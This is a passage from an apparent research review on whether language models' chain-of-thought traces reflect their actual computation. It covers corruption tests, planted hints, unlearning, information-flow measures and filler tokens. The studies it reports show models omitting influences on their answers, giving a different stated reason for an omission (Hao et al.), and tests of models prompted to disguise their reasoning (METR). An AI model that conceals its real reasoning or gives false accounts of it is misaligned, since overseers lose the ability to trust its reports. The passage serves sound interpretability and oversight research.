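| Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 29% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more easily from larger errors, but GPT-4 mostly corrected them in writing and Claude 3 Opus almost never did. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes raised Claude's rate of written corrections from 2–4% to 12–17%.

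If the written steps lead to 22 but the model answers 24, it must have reached 24 in some way the text doesn't show. Such a silent repair is stronger evidence that the trace is incomplete than an unchanged answer alone, because a model that keeps its answer may have corrected the error openly.

Aravindan and Kejriwal give examples of similar differences. Given 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini continued with 54 and gave a final answer of 27 instead of 28. Given 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large, given the same error, wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then used the right value without identifying the error. The first result is off by 2 and the second by 56, so the difference in responses may be due as much to the size of the error as to the model.

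Reasoning models often react to an edit with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label the 20 sentences after each edit. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended with the right answer.

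Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed many of the doubts from the existing text, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including those that made a step false. Lanham and colleagues had found paraphrasing harmless, but their model wrote only a few sentences per question, which left it much less room to reconsider. Von Recum's paraphrase also rewrote everything up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed a single step, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the style of one step harms accuracy more than making it false.

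von Recum and colleagues regard doubt as a central part of recovery. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after the edits in a set of logic problems. This raised the pass rate by 7 to 21 points when the edit had switched to another topic, but by only about 1 point or less after a wrong step or a made-up fact. The models were already recovering from most of the false statements, so there was little room to improve. Still, the clearest benefit of a prompted doubt was in getting the model back to the question.

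Recovery can also make a trace much longer. The paper reports an increase of more than 200%, which comes mainly from the inserted Wikipedia paragraphs. After a wrong step, the average increase was between 41% and 68%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus accounts for most of it. That model wrote traces about five times as long even when the inserted step was correct. The other eight models' traces grew by 9% to 32% after a wrong step.

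### Asking a model to follow the error, or to find it

In most of these experiments, the model has to decide for itself what to do with the false step. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Saffarini instead asked for two separate answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 30 problems. Each model's trace for each problem was corrupted once in each of four ways, for a total of 1,320 trials: an arithmetic error, a reversed inference, a swapped fact and a deleted step.

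The models followed the corrupted reasoning in 56.1% of trials. The newest large models did so in 67% to 69% of trials, older ones in 50% to 59%, and the smallest in 35% to 42%. Saffarini calls this rate "faithfulness", which would mean that faithfulness improves with newer and larger models. Lanham and colleagues found the reverse trend with size. The two results needn't conflict, because Saffarini told the models to follow the corrupted reasoning, and a more capable model may be better at carrying out that instruction. An answer worked out from scratch is closer to what a user would normally want than one that follows the corrupted reasoning.

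Saffarini also writes that the trace fails to drive the answer in "roughly a fifth of trials". That is hard to reconcile with 56.1%, which leaves 43.9%. The definition of a decorative trace may explain the difference. It requires both that the answer stay the same after the corruption and that the model be able to repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. Perhaps only about half of the 43.9% met both conditions. But Saffarini gives no breakdown, and a companion abstract, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, reports the same trials without the claim about a fifth, so 56.1% is the safer figure to use.

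The same models rarely reported the errors. When Saffarini showed them a corrupted trace and asked whether it contained a mistake, they detected one in 4.1% of trials with a hint (about 54 of 1,320) and 1.5% of trials without a hint (about 5 of 330).

These rates are surprisingly low. On an existing test that asks models to locate the first mistake in a trace, von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 succeeded 64% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Presentation may explain part of the gap. When Saffarini divided the traces under headings like "Step 1" and "Step 2", apparent detection rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to the models matching pieces of text. The low rates come from traces left in the models' original paragraphs, which are more realistic. Also, a quarter of the corruptions in the full set were deletions, which may leave no false statement to identify.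 The results show that a model's failure to report a mistake is poor evidence that there isn't one, but they don't settle how well models find errors in general.

### The line that states the answer

The most serious criticism of corruption tests is that a model may give the wrong answer only because it copied the last line of the trace. Solutions in popular problem sets usually end with a sentence like "The answer is 24", and an experimenter who corrupts the last part of such a solution may change that sentence too.

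In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, read complete GSM8K solutions and then state the answers. Corrupting the first or middle third of a solution did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. On that evidence, the important reasoning seems to happen at the end.

Garcia then removed the sentence that stated the answer and left the other steps alone. The model still got 96% right, so the remaining steps were enough. But corrupting the last third now cut accuracy by only 4 points, to 92%. Most of the original effect had therefore come from the sentence stating the answer, which contained no reasoning.

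A further experiment varied the steps and the last line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer this often:

| | Right last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps made almost no difference when the last line was correct. This result could most easily mislead someone, because the model appears to reason its way past a series of errors. But when the last line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%.

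The position of the statement mattered as well as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. On a set of problems whose solutions never restate the answer, the beginning, which sets out the quantities, was the vulnerable part. Corrupting the first third of these solutions cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%.

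Models can still need their own steps to reach an answer. Garcia also interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing its own solutions and asked for an answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 56% after the complete solution, so it needed the steps. Yet when it reread its own solutions with the final answer altered, it followed the wrong answer 69% of the time. A model can use text quite differently while writing it than once it is finished, and a test that only asks for an answer measures how the model uses finished text.

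The problem is smaller in experiments where the model resumes its reasoning, because the experimenter normally deletes everything after the edit and the model has to write its own last line. It also shrinks as models get larger. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the model followed the wrong last line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Other factors matter too, since the newer Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time. Garcia tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the results cast most doubt on conclusions about small models.

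Some researchers have begun to account for this effect. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests an AI grader, and one of its edits replaces the right answer wherever it appears in the trace. The steps and the last line then show the same wrong number, so the grader can't detect the error from a mismatch between them.

### Three controls

Garcia proposes that every corruption test should start by checking how well the model does from the question alone. If it does about as well without a trace as with one, an unchanged answer after an edit shows very little, because the model may never have needed the text. In symbols, where each *a* is a level of accuracy, the test needs:

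a(trace) − a(question only) > ε

Here ε is a minimum gap that the experimenter can distinguish from chance. Only after that does it make sense to ask whether a corrupted part was load-bearing:

a(trace) − a(corrupted trace) > 0

For Qwen 2.5-3B on GSM8K, the first difference is 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91, so the model needed the text. Corrupting the last third gives a difference of 0.97 − 0.21 = 0.76.

Another control is to record where the solutions state their final answer. If they state it in a fixed place, Garcia recommends repeating the test without that statement. The last control is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, because corrupting only one position can't show whether the answer is sensitive to the calculation or only to the sentence at that position.

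Replacing the answer with a filler sentence can itself affect the model's answers. One filler Garcia used, "Let me verify this computation", led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. Garcia switched to a more neutral sentence, but the model's accuracy before any corruption was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the original solutions.

ARC Easy, one of the tasks in Lanham's table, would almost certainly fail the question-only control, because the model got 96% right with or without a trace. We would expect its scores of 0.02 and 0.07 if the model can answer the questions directly, so they don't show that the model would ignore its reasoning on harder questions.

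On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only 1 point, so this set might also fail the control. But editing the trace changed the answer more often than on any other set except AQuA. The trace was clearly influencing the answers, but it helped about as often as it hurt. A control based on accuracy is therefore useful for interpreting answers that stay the same, but relying on it can mean discarding good evidence that a trace matters. Comparing individual answers with and without a trace would avoid this.

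Bentham and colleagues argued in 2024 that scores like Lanham's partly track accuracy. In the table, the two question sets with the lowest accuracy without a reasoning trace (AQuA and LogiQA) and the three with the highest (OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets) rank in exactly the opposite order on the score for added mistakes. The three sets in the middle break the pattern. A low score may therefore show that the model could answer the questions without the trace, and a comparison between two models may mostly show which one could do so more often.

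### What an unchanged answer can mean

If a model keeps its answer after someone makes one of its steps false, the question may have been easy and the model may have answered without using the reasoning. The question-only control can reveal this, and such bypassing is the most likely explanation for most of the ARC Easy results.

The model may instead have repaired the error. If it did so openly, the continuation will show the correction. Silent repairs are harder to establish, because the experimenter has to confirm that the false step would have changed the answer if left uncorrected, as Yee and colleagues did. Either kind of repair reflects well on the model, but the step was still relevant because the model had to overcome a wrong number.

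A step can also be redundant, meaning the model would use it but can get the same information elsewhere. In the extreme case, the last line still states the right answer. Redundancy would explain GPT-4's near-perfect recovery from copying errors, since the right number was still in the earlier text. It would also explain Garcia's result for Qwen 2.5-32B, which got 30% right from the question alone but at least 98% with any one third of the solution corrupted, so it benefited from the text without needing any particular third. Corrupting one step at a time will make every redundant step look useless, even if removing them all would make the answer wrong. Experimenters can check for redundancy by corrupting several places at once, and some have looked for the duplicate information in the model's internal activations.

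Finally, the model may have ignored the step. An unchanged answer justifies this conclusion only once the other explanations have been ruled out, although it is the one people usually draw. Multiple-choice tests add another explanation to rule out, because the Huhulian calculation could have gone wrong and still produced a result closest to the original option.

A model that ignores a false step and one that catches and corrects it get the same score on a corruption test, though a reader should treat their work very differently. The score also covers only planted errors, which may differ from those the model makes itself. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had produced unaided, and only 7 contained a calculation error of the kind they had been inserting, carried through to the end.

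## Tests of whether the trace reflects the computation

A corruption test can show that an answer depends on the written steps, but not whether something unmentioned also influenced it. To look for omissions, researchers introduce an influence and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models several multiple-choice examples whose right answer was always A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

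Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the procedure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model doesn't switch to C, they drop the question, because the hint had no visible effect. If it does switch, they count the new trace as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't.

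This procedure also produces wrong steps. If the hint points to a wrong option and the model argues for it, the argument must contain a false or invalid step. The model may have written that step only because the hint had already supplied the conclusion.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and an answer in the grading code. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The rate was below 20% in many individual settings, which is probably why Basu and Chakraborty cite the result as 1–20%.

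### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava found that three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mentioned the hint even less often. At least 80% of the traces left it out with every hint and question set. But they object to calling these traces unfaithful, because a model's computation consists of many operations running in parallel, and any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A trace that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it does say.

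Their best evidence comes from combining the original question, without the hint, with a trace that the model wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the increase must have come through the words of the trace, because the hint itself is gone. They compare this indirect effect with the direct effect of adding the hint while keeping the original trace:

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

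direct effect = average of [p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question, and c is the trace the model wrote for it. The question with the hint is x′, and the trace the model wrote for that version is c′.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and question set, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata stated the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. So the hint often led the model to write an argument, which then influenced the answer. Such a trace is incomplete because it omits the hint's role, which is what the reader most needs to know.

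Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the estimate reached about 90% at *k* = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With the metadata or black-square hints, it barely rose for any model. They interpret a rise with *k* as a sign that a single trace didn't have room for everything.

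The curve would rise regardless of why the model omits the hint. A model that mentions the hint 13% of the time will mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who reads only one trace will find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

### Clues that take some working out

Another reply is that the hints were too easy. A model can process "the professor thinks it's C" in a single pass of computation, so it gains nothing by writing it down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a version of the test with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

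METR also wanted to rule out guessing, because a model can guess the hinted option in a multiple-choice test without using the hint. It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then added a clue to the answer, so a model that now got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. One clue was a note on a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add 4 to the solution.

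METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It collected 21,272 traces in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. The model plausibly hid both its working and its use of the clue in only three of them.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passes if it either shows every major step of the reasoning or mentions the clue. In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model says it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows all the working, even though the dream is fabricated. When METR checked only whether the traces mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues. The evidence that traces show the calculation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they accurately show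 its source.

A reader can often spot the clue's influence anyway. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had really solved the problem. o3 recognised 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the other model didn't need to write about them.

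The models usually ignored the clues, in many cases more than 85% of the time, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may also have made the models more open about using them. METR tried to address this by prompting the models to disguise their reasoning, and the results held up under modest pressure to do so.

### A cue inside the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the cue in the trace instead of the prompt. They asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers started the model's trace with a thought that it should leave that item out. In the extreme version, the stated reason was hatred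 of humans. In a more plausible version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Still listed the item (extreme) | Still listed the item (plausible) | Gave the planted reason (extreme) | Gave the planted reason (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
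| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The planted thoughts strongly affected the answers, but the models seldom acknowledged the extreme ones. They usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In one rare acknowledgment, the model described an "emotionally charged instruction" in its private thinking, so it evidently had access to the text.

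The trace here contained the real reason in full, and the false account came in the later explanation. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore a poor substitute for reading its trace. The admission rates may also be too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, which is the total number of lists they collected with planted thoughts. If that total includes lists that still named Einstein, the researchers sometimes asked the model to explain an omission it hadn't made.

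These requests have no single right answer, so little in them would lead a model to override a planted thought. In the mathematics experiments, where a planted error conflicted with the facts of the problem, strong models usually recovered.

### Unlearning a step

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek and colleagues change the model itself, whereas the tests above all change the text a model reads. They take one step from a trace and train the model to be less likely to produce that step, while trying to keep the rest of its behaviour the same. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing a trace. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on something the step expressed.

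A trace passes if this happens for any of its steps. In symbols, it passes if there is a step *i* for which

M(x) ≠ Mᵢ(x)

where M(x) is the original model's answer to question x and Mᵢ(x) is its answer after unlearning step *i*.

Unlearning a reasoning step can detect a kind of faithfulness that corruption tests miss. A model that knows the square root of 144 will answer 12 even if the line "144 = 12 × 12" in its trace is corrupted. But if making the model unlearn that line leads it to answer wrongly, the line expressed knowledge the model was using.

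Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to traces that had failed the hint test. At least half passed for Llama 3.2 3B with every hint and question set, and for Llama 3 8B in most settings. For Gemma 3 4B, the share that passed ranged from 0% to 55%.

A pass doesn't show that the trace disclosed the role of the hint. The method only works on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so in these cases the hint was enough to produce the hinted answer without one. The unlearning is also imprecise. In the Gemma runs, it made the target step only 13% to 31% less likely, and it changed 1.5% to 7.5% of answers to unrelated questions. A long trace has more chances to pass by accident, since one step is enough for a pass.

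These experiments didn't look specifically at false steps, but the method might be useful for studying them. If unlearning a false statement changed the model's answer, that would suggest the model had learned the falsehood and might use it again on another problem.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure faithfulness without designing a new hint for every task. They argue that when a trace is faithful, the information that determines the answer should pass from the prompt into the trace and from there to the answer, not directly from the prompt to the answer. They divide this requirement into three properties.

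A trace is *sufficient* if it contains enough to settle the answer:

H(A | C) is low

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain. Jia and colleagues estimate it by having a different model read the trace and measuring how uncertain that model still is about the answer.

A trace is *complete* if the prompt has nothing to add about the answer once the trace is known:

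I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here, the mutual information I is how much the prompt would further reduce uncertainty about the answer. A trace that leaves out an influential hint fails this condition.

A trace is *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. Establishing this requires an intervention, so a formula based only on finished transcripts is not enough.

To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues interfere with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces later ones. They block the answer from attending to the prompt, then separately block it from attending to the trace, and see how far the answer's probabilities move each time:

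shortcut = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A complete trace should have a low shortcut score, and a necessary trace should have a high necessity score. In an invented example with two options, the model gives the hinted one a probability of 90%, which falls to 60% when the answer can't attend to the prompt. The shortcut score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits, so the prompt was still influencing the answer directly.

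Blocking attention removes only the direct connection between the prompt and the answer. The model processed the trace with access to the prompt, so its internal representation of the trace can carry information that the words don't express. A hint could therefore influence the answer through the trace without a reader being able to see it there. Zaman and Srivastava's swapping method avoids this problem because the model reprocesses the trace with a prompt that doesn't contain the hint.

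As an alternative to blocking, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's representation. They then compare how much of the total sensitivity comes from the prompt and how much from the trace.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models answering hinted science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen's traces also scored as more faithful on the entropy and sensitivity measures. The necessity score based on blocking attention gave the opposite ranking, so they do not consider it reliable by itself. The check is limited because it covers only two models and its standard is the hint test, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

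A trace can be sufficient, complete and necessary even when its reasoning is invalid. The pupil's note "cancel the sixes, so 16/64 = 1/4" has all three properties.

### Steps written after the model has settled on an answer

A model may also keep writing out reasoning after it has settled on an answer internally, which researchers call performative reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems.

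They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state partway through its computation into probabilities for the next word. At the end of each step, they measured the probability of the right answer and treated the model as committed if that probability was above 30%. They also checked whether the right answer had appeared in the written text so far. On average, the two signals agreed at 62% of steps.

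Li and colleagues flag a step as "confabulated" if the two signals disagree and the internal probability has changed by less than 0.02 since the previous step. Such steps made up 58% of the mismatches they detected. For their experiments, they used only traces in which no other kind of mismatch was prominent, and picked the flagged step where the right answer had the highest internal probability.

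The flagging rule by itself doesn't show that a model had committed to an answer early. It would also flag a step if the text had already given the answer but the internal probability was still low. About 85% of flagged steps came from traces in which the model had not committed at least two steps before stating the answer. Picking the step with the highest probability reduces this problem in the experiments, but the 58% figure shouldn't be taken as the share of mismatches that are performative.

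In 1,733 traces, Li and colleagues replaced the flagged step with text of the same length from another problem's trace, left everything else in place, and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. It fell by 2.0 points when they instead replaced a step one or two places away from the flagged one, and by 2.1 points when they replaced a random unflagged step.

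Some tasks showed larger effects than the average. Replacing the flagged steps lowered accuracy by 0.088 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems in which each step depends closely on the others, and raised it by 0.097 on a task of tracking objects as people swap them. PrOntoQA was the only set where accuracy fell, so a step that looks performative may still matter when later steps build on it.

Replacing even the unflagged steps lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The replacement text was also irrelevant rather than false, and the model could still copy the answer from any later line that stated it. The experiment is good evidence that the models didn't need the flagged steps, but it doesn't show that a plausible error in the same place would have left their answers unchanged.

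### Why a single step rarely matters

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used only mathematics problems for which the models needed their traces. Each model had to solve the problem with written reasoning and fail in at least four of five attempts without it.

Nikankin and colleagues then altered one step at a time in four ways: deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing its internal activations with an average taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the changes had no meaningful effect, which they attribute to redundancy. None of the edits inserted an error, so the result concerns missing or reworded steps rather than false ones.

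To find out which steps mattered together, the researchers first cut each trace at the point where the model could already give the answer. They then removed as many of the earlier steps as they could while the model still reliably reached the right answer. When they used the model's internal signals to decide what to remove, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps before the cut were enough, depending on the model and problem set.

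The text was a poor guide to which steps these were. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the traces and ranked the steps by importance, but using its ranking to remove steps left more of them than removing steps in random order, in all ten combinations of model and problem set. Ranking the steps by internal signals did better than random order in nine of the ten.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether a step was removable. The probe was right about 80% of the time or more, while Gemini was right at most 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%. The probe needed only the activations up to the end of that step, so they already contained some information about the step's importance before the model wrote the rest. A grader who reads the trace and dismisses an error as peripheral could easily be wrong.

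Basu and Chakraborty's results show that a trace can matter a great deal as a whole even when its individual sentences rarely do. On grade-school mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 got 2% right when it answered directly and 96% when it wrote out its reasoning, yet deleting one sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time, so redundancy varies greatly between models.

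Basu and Chakraborty also test whether a single sentence is enough to recover the answer, which they call "sufficiency". They count a high score against a model because it suggests that the other sentences were unnecessary. Jia and colleagues apply the word to the whole trace and treat high sufficiency as a good sign. Kimi scored 91% on the single-sentence test, which is surprising because it got only 2% right without a trace. One sentence from the middle of a calculation rarely contains the answer, so the model may have redone the reasoning before it replied. If so, its low necessity score partly reflects its ability to redo the work.

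### What a wrong step reveals about the answer's origin

Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is C, and the model's trace reaches C through a wrong multiplication. The model may have settled on C before multiplying, and it might multiply correctly without the hint. Correcting the multiplication might only lead it to make a different mistake on the way to C. A reader who doesn't know about the hint will probably conclude that the model is bad at multiplication, which can mislead them when they try to predict its next mistake. In an unfaithful trace like this, the wrong step may not show anything about how the model reached its answer. If the reader suspects a particular cue, asking the question again without it is a better test than studying the wrong step.

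A wrong step is more informative when the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing out its reasoning. METR's results suggest that the steps in such a trace usually reflect how the model got its answer, even if the trace misrepresents where those steps came from.

Altering a step without changing the answer doesn't show that the model was concealing its real reasoning. The step may have been an honest double-check of a result the trace had already reached. Concealment requires some other influence on the answer that the trace omits or misrepresents. Researchers can establish this by planting the influence themselves, and can sometimes infer it from other behaviour, such as contradictory answers to paired questions.

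## Models trained on wrong steps

Corruption tests check whether one of a trained model's answers depended on a particular step. Other researchers have put wrong steps into the examples a model learns from, to test whether it needs correct steps to learn to give correct answers. If a model can learn to answer well from wrong steps, a high score on answers is weak evidence about the quality of the steps it writes.

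### Invalid examples and rows of dots

The first experiments of this kind changed only the prompt. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reported that models did surprisingly well when the worked examples in their prompts contained invalid reasoning. Critics replied that the tasks were few and easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore tried 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than people. One of their invalid examples simplifies "not (not not True)" by dropping one "not" and then another, each time on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. This leaves "not True", which is False. The correct answer is also False, because the second error undoes the first.

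Valid examples gave the best average accuracy, with invalid ones close behind and answer-only examples last. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one model, OpenAI's Codex. They also found that the standard, human-written examples for at least three of the tasks contained errors. One example replaces −41 with −61 and then gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the right answer to −41 × −3.

An example in a prompt can show a model how to lay out a solution without teaching it how to reason. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that the traces models wrote after invalid examples looked much like those they wrote after valid ones. The models probably copied the layout and ignored the logic, so these experiments don't show that a model's own steps can be invalid without harm.

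Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the reasoning steps with meaningless dots. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter model to detect whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when it answered immediately, and 100% with a row of dots before the answer. The dots gave it extra positions at which to compute, so it could add many pairs at once and then look for a third number to complete each one.

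Dots can't replace a long chain of steps where each result depends on the one before, because the model writes down no results for later passes to use. The model also had trouble learning to use the dots. It needed training on written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums, and it almost never learned from solutions whose steps built on one another.

Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2023, but some newer models benefit from filler text without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without writing out any reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Three hundred words of lorem ipsum dummy text worked equally well. With written reasoning, the model solved 91%, so the gain from meaningless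 text was about an eighth of the gain from reasoning.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do intermediate work over such filler that doesn't appear in the text. One of their questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. From the models' internal states at the filler positions alone, they recovered intermediate values, such as these two atomic numbers, 82% to 94% of the time. When they copied the internal states for 100 dots from one question into another, DeepSeek V3 gave an answer based on the first question's fact in 13% of cases.

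### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that looks like reasoning but belongs to a different problem. They used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, with traces from a standard search method called A*. A* keeps a list of squares to explore, repeatedly takes the one with the lowest total of steps so far plus estimated distance to the goal, and adds that square's neighbours to the list. Each trace is a log of these operations. A program can replay the log and reject it if, for example, an operation enters a wall or takes a square that was never on the list.

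The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For one group, each training example contained only a maze and its correct path. A second group's examples also included the correct search log, placed before the path. A third group's examples had a log from an unrelated maze in that position, but still ended with the correct path. The table gives the share of new mazes each model solved, counting any legal route to the goal.

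| Trained on | Tested on | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes | Branching mazes | 10% | 80% | 83% |
| Branching mazes | Long corridors | 0% | 54% | 53% |
| Branching mazes | Caves | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | not reported | 56% | 89% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | not reported | 62% | 95% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as the models trained on correct ones. On mazes with scattered walls, even the model trained on correct traces wrote an invalid trace before 19% of its correct paths. In a separate test on branching mazes, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 88% to 52% as the required search grew longer than any in training.

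Accuracy dipped when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the training traces for irrelevant ones and recovered when they swapped them all. They conclude that the benefit comes from a consistent pattern in the traces, whatever the traces mean. A simple explanation would be that a model that sees only irrelevant traces can learn to treat them as filler, while a model that sees a mixture can't tell which to use.

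They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training favours the successful ones. This did not reliably improve the traces. Of the two models trained on correct traces, the one for scattered walls improved from 56% to 89% accuracy, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The one for branching mazes improved from 80% to 90%, while its trace validity barely changed. The swapped-trace version reached 99.5% accuracy without producing a single valid trace.

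The result for swapped traces is weaker in a larger model already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on branching mazes. On long corridors, it solved 78% after path-only training, 99% after training on correct traces and 77% after training on swapped ones. They consider the swapped-trace result broadly consistent with their other findings, because the model had solved only about 1% before any of this training. But path-only training improved the model at least as much, so the swapped traces added nothing.

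### A word problem that a program can check

A search log is not much like the argument a person would write. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a study that shares two authors with the maze work, used arithmetic word problems from a synthetic collection called iGSM. A program generates each problem and keeps a record of which quantities depend on which. In one of them:

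- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the intestine.)
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that after each calculation only the remainder on division by 23 counts. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter:

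| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

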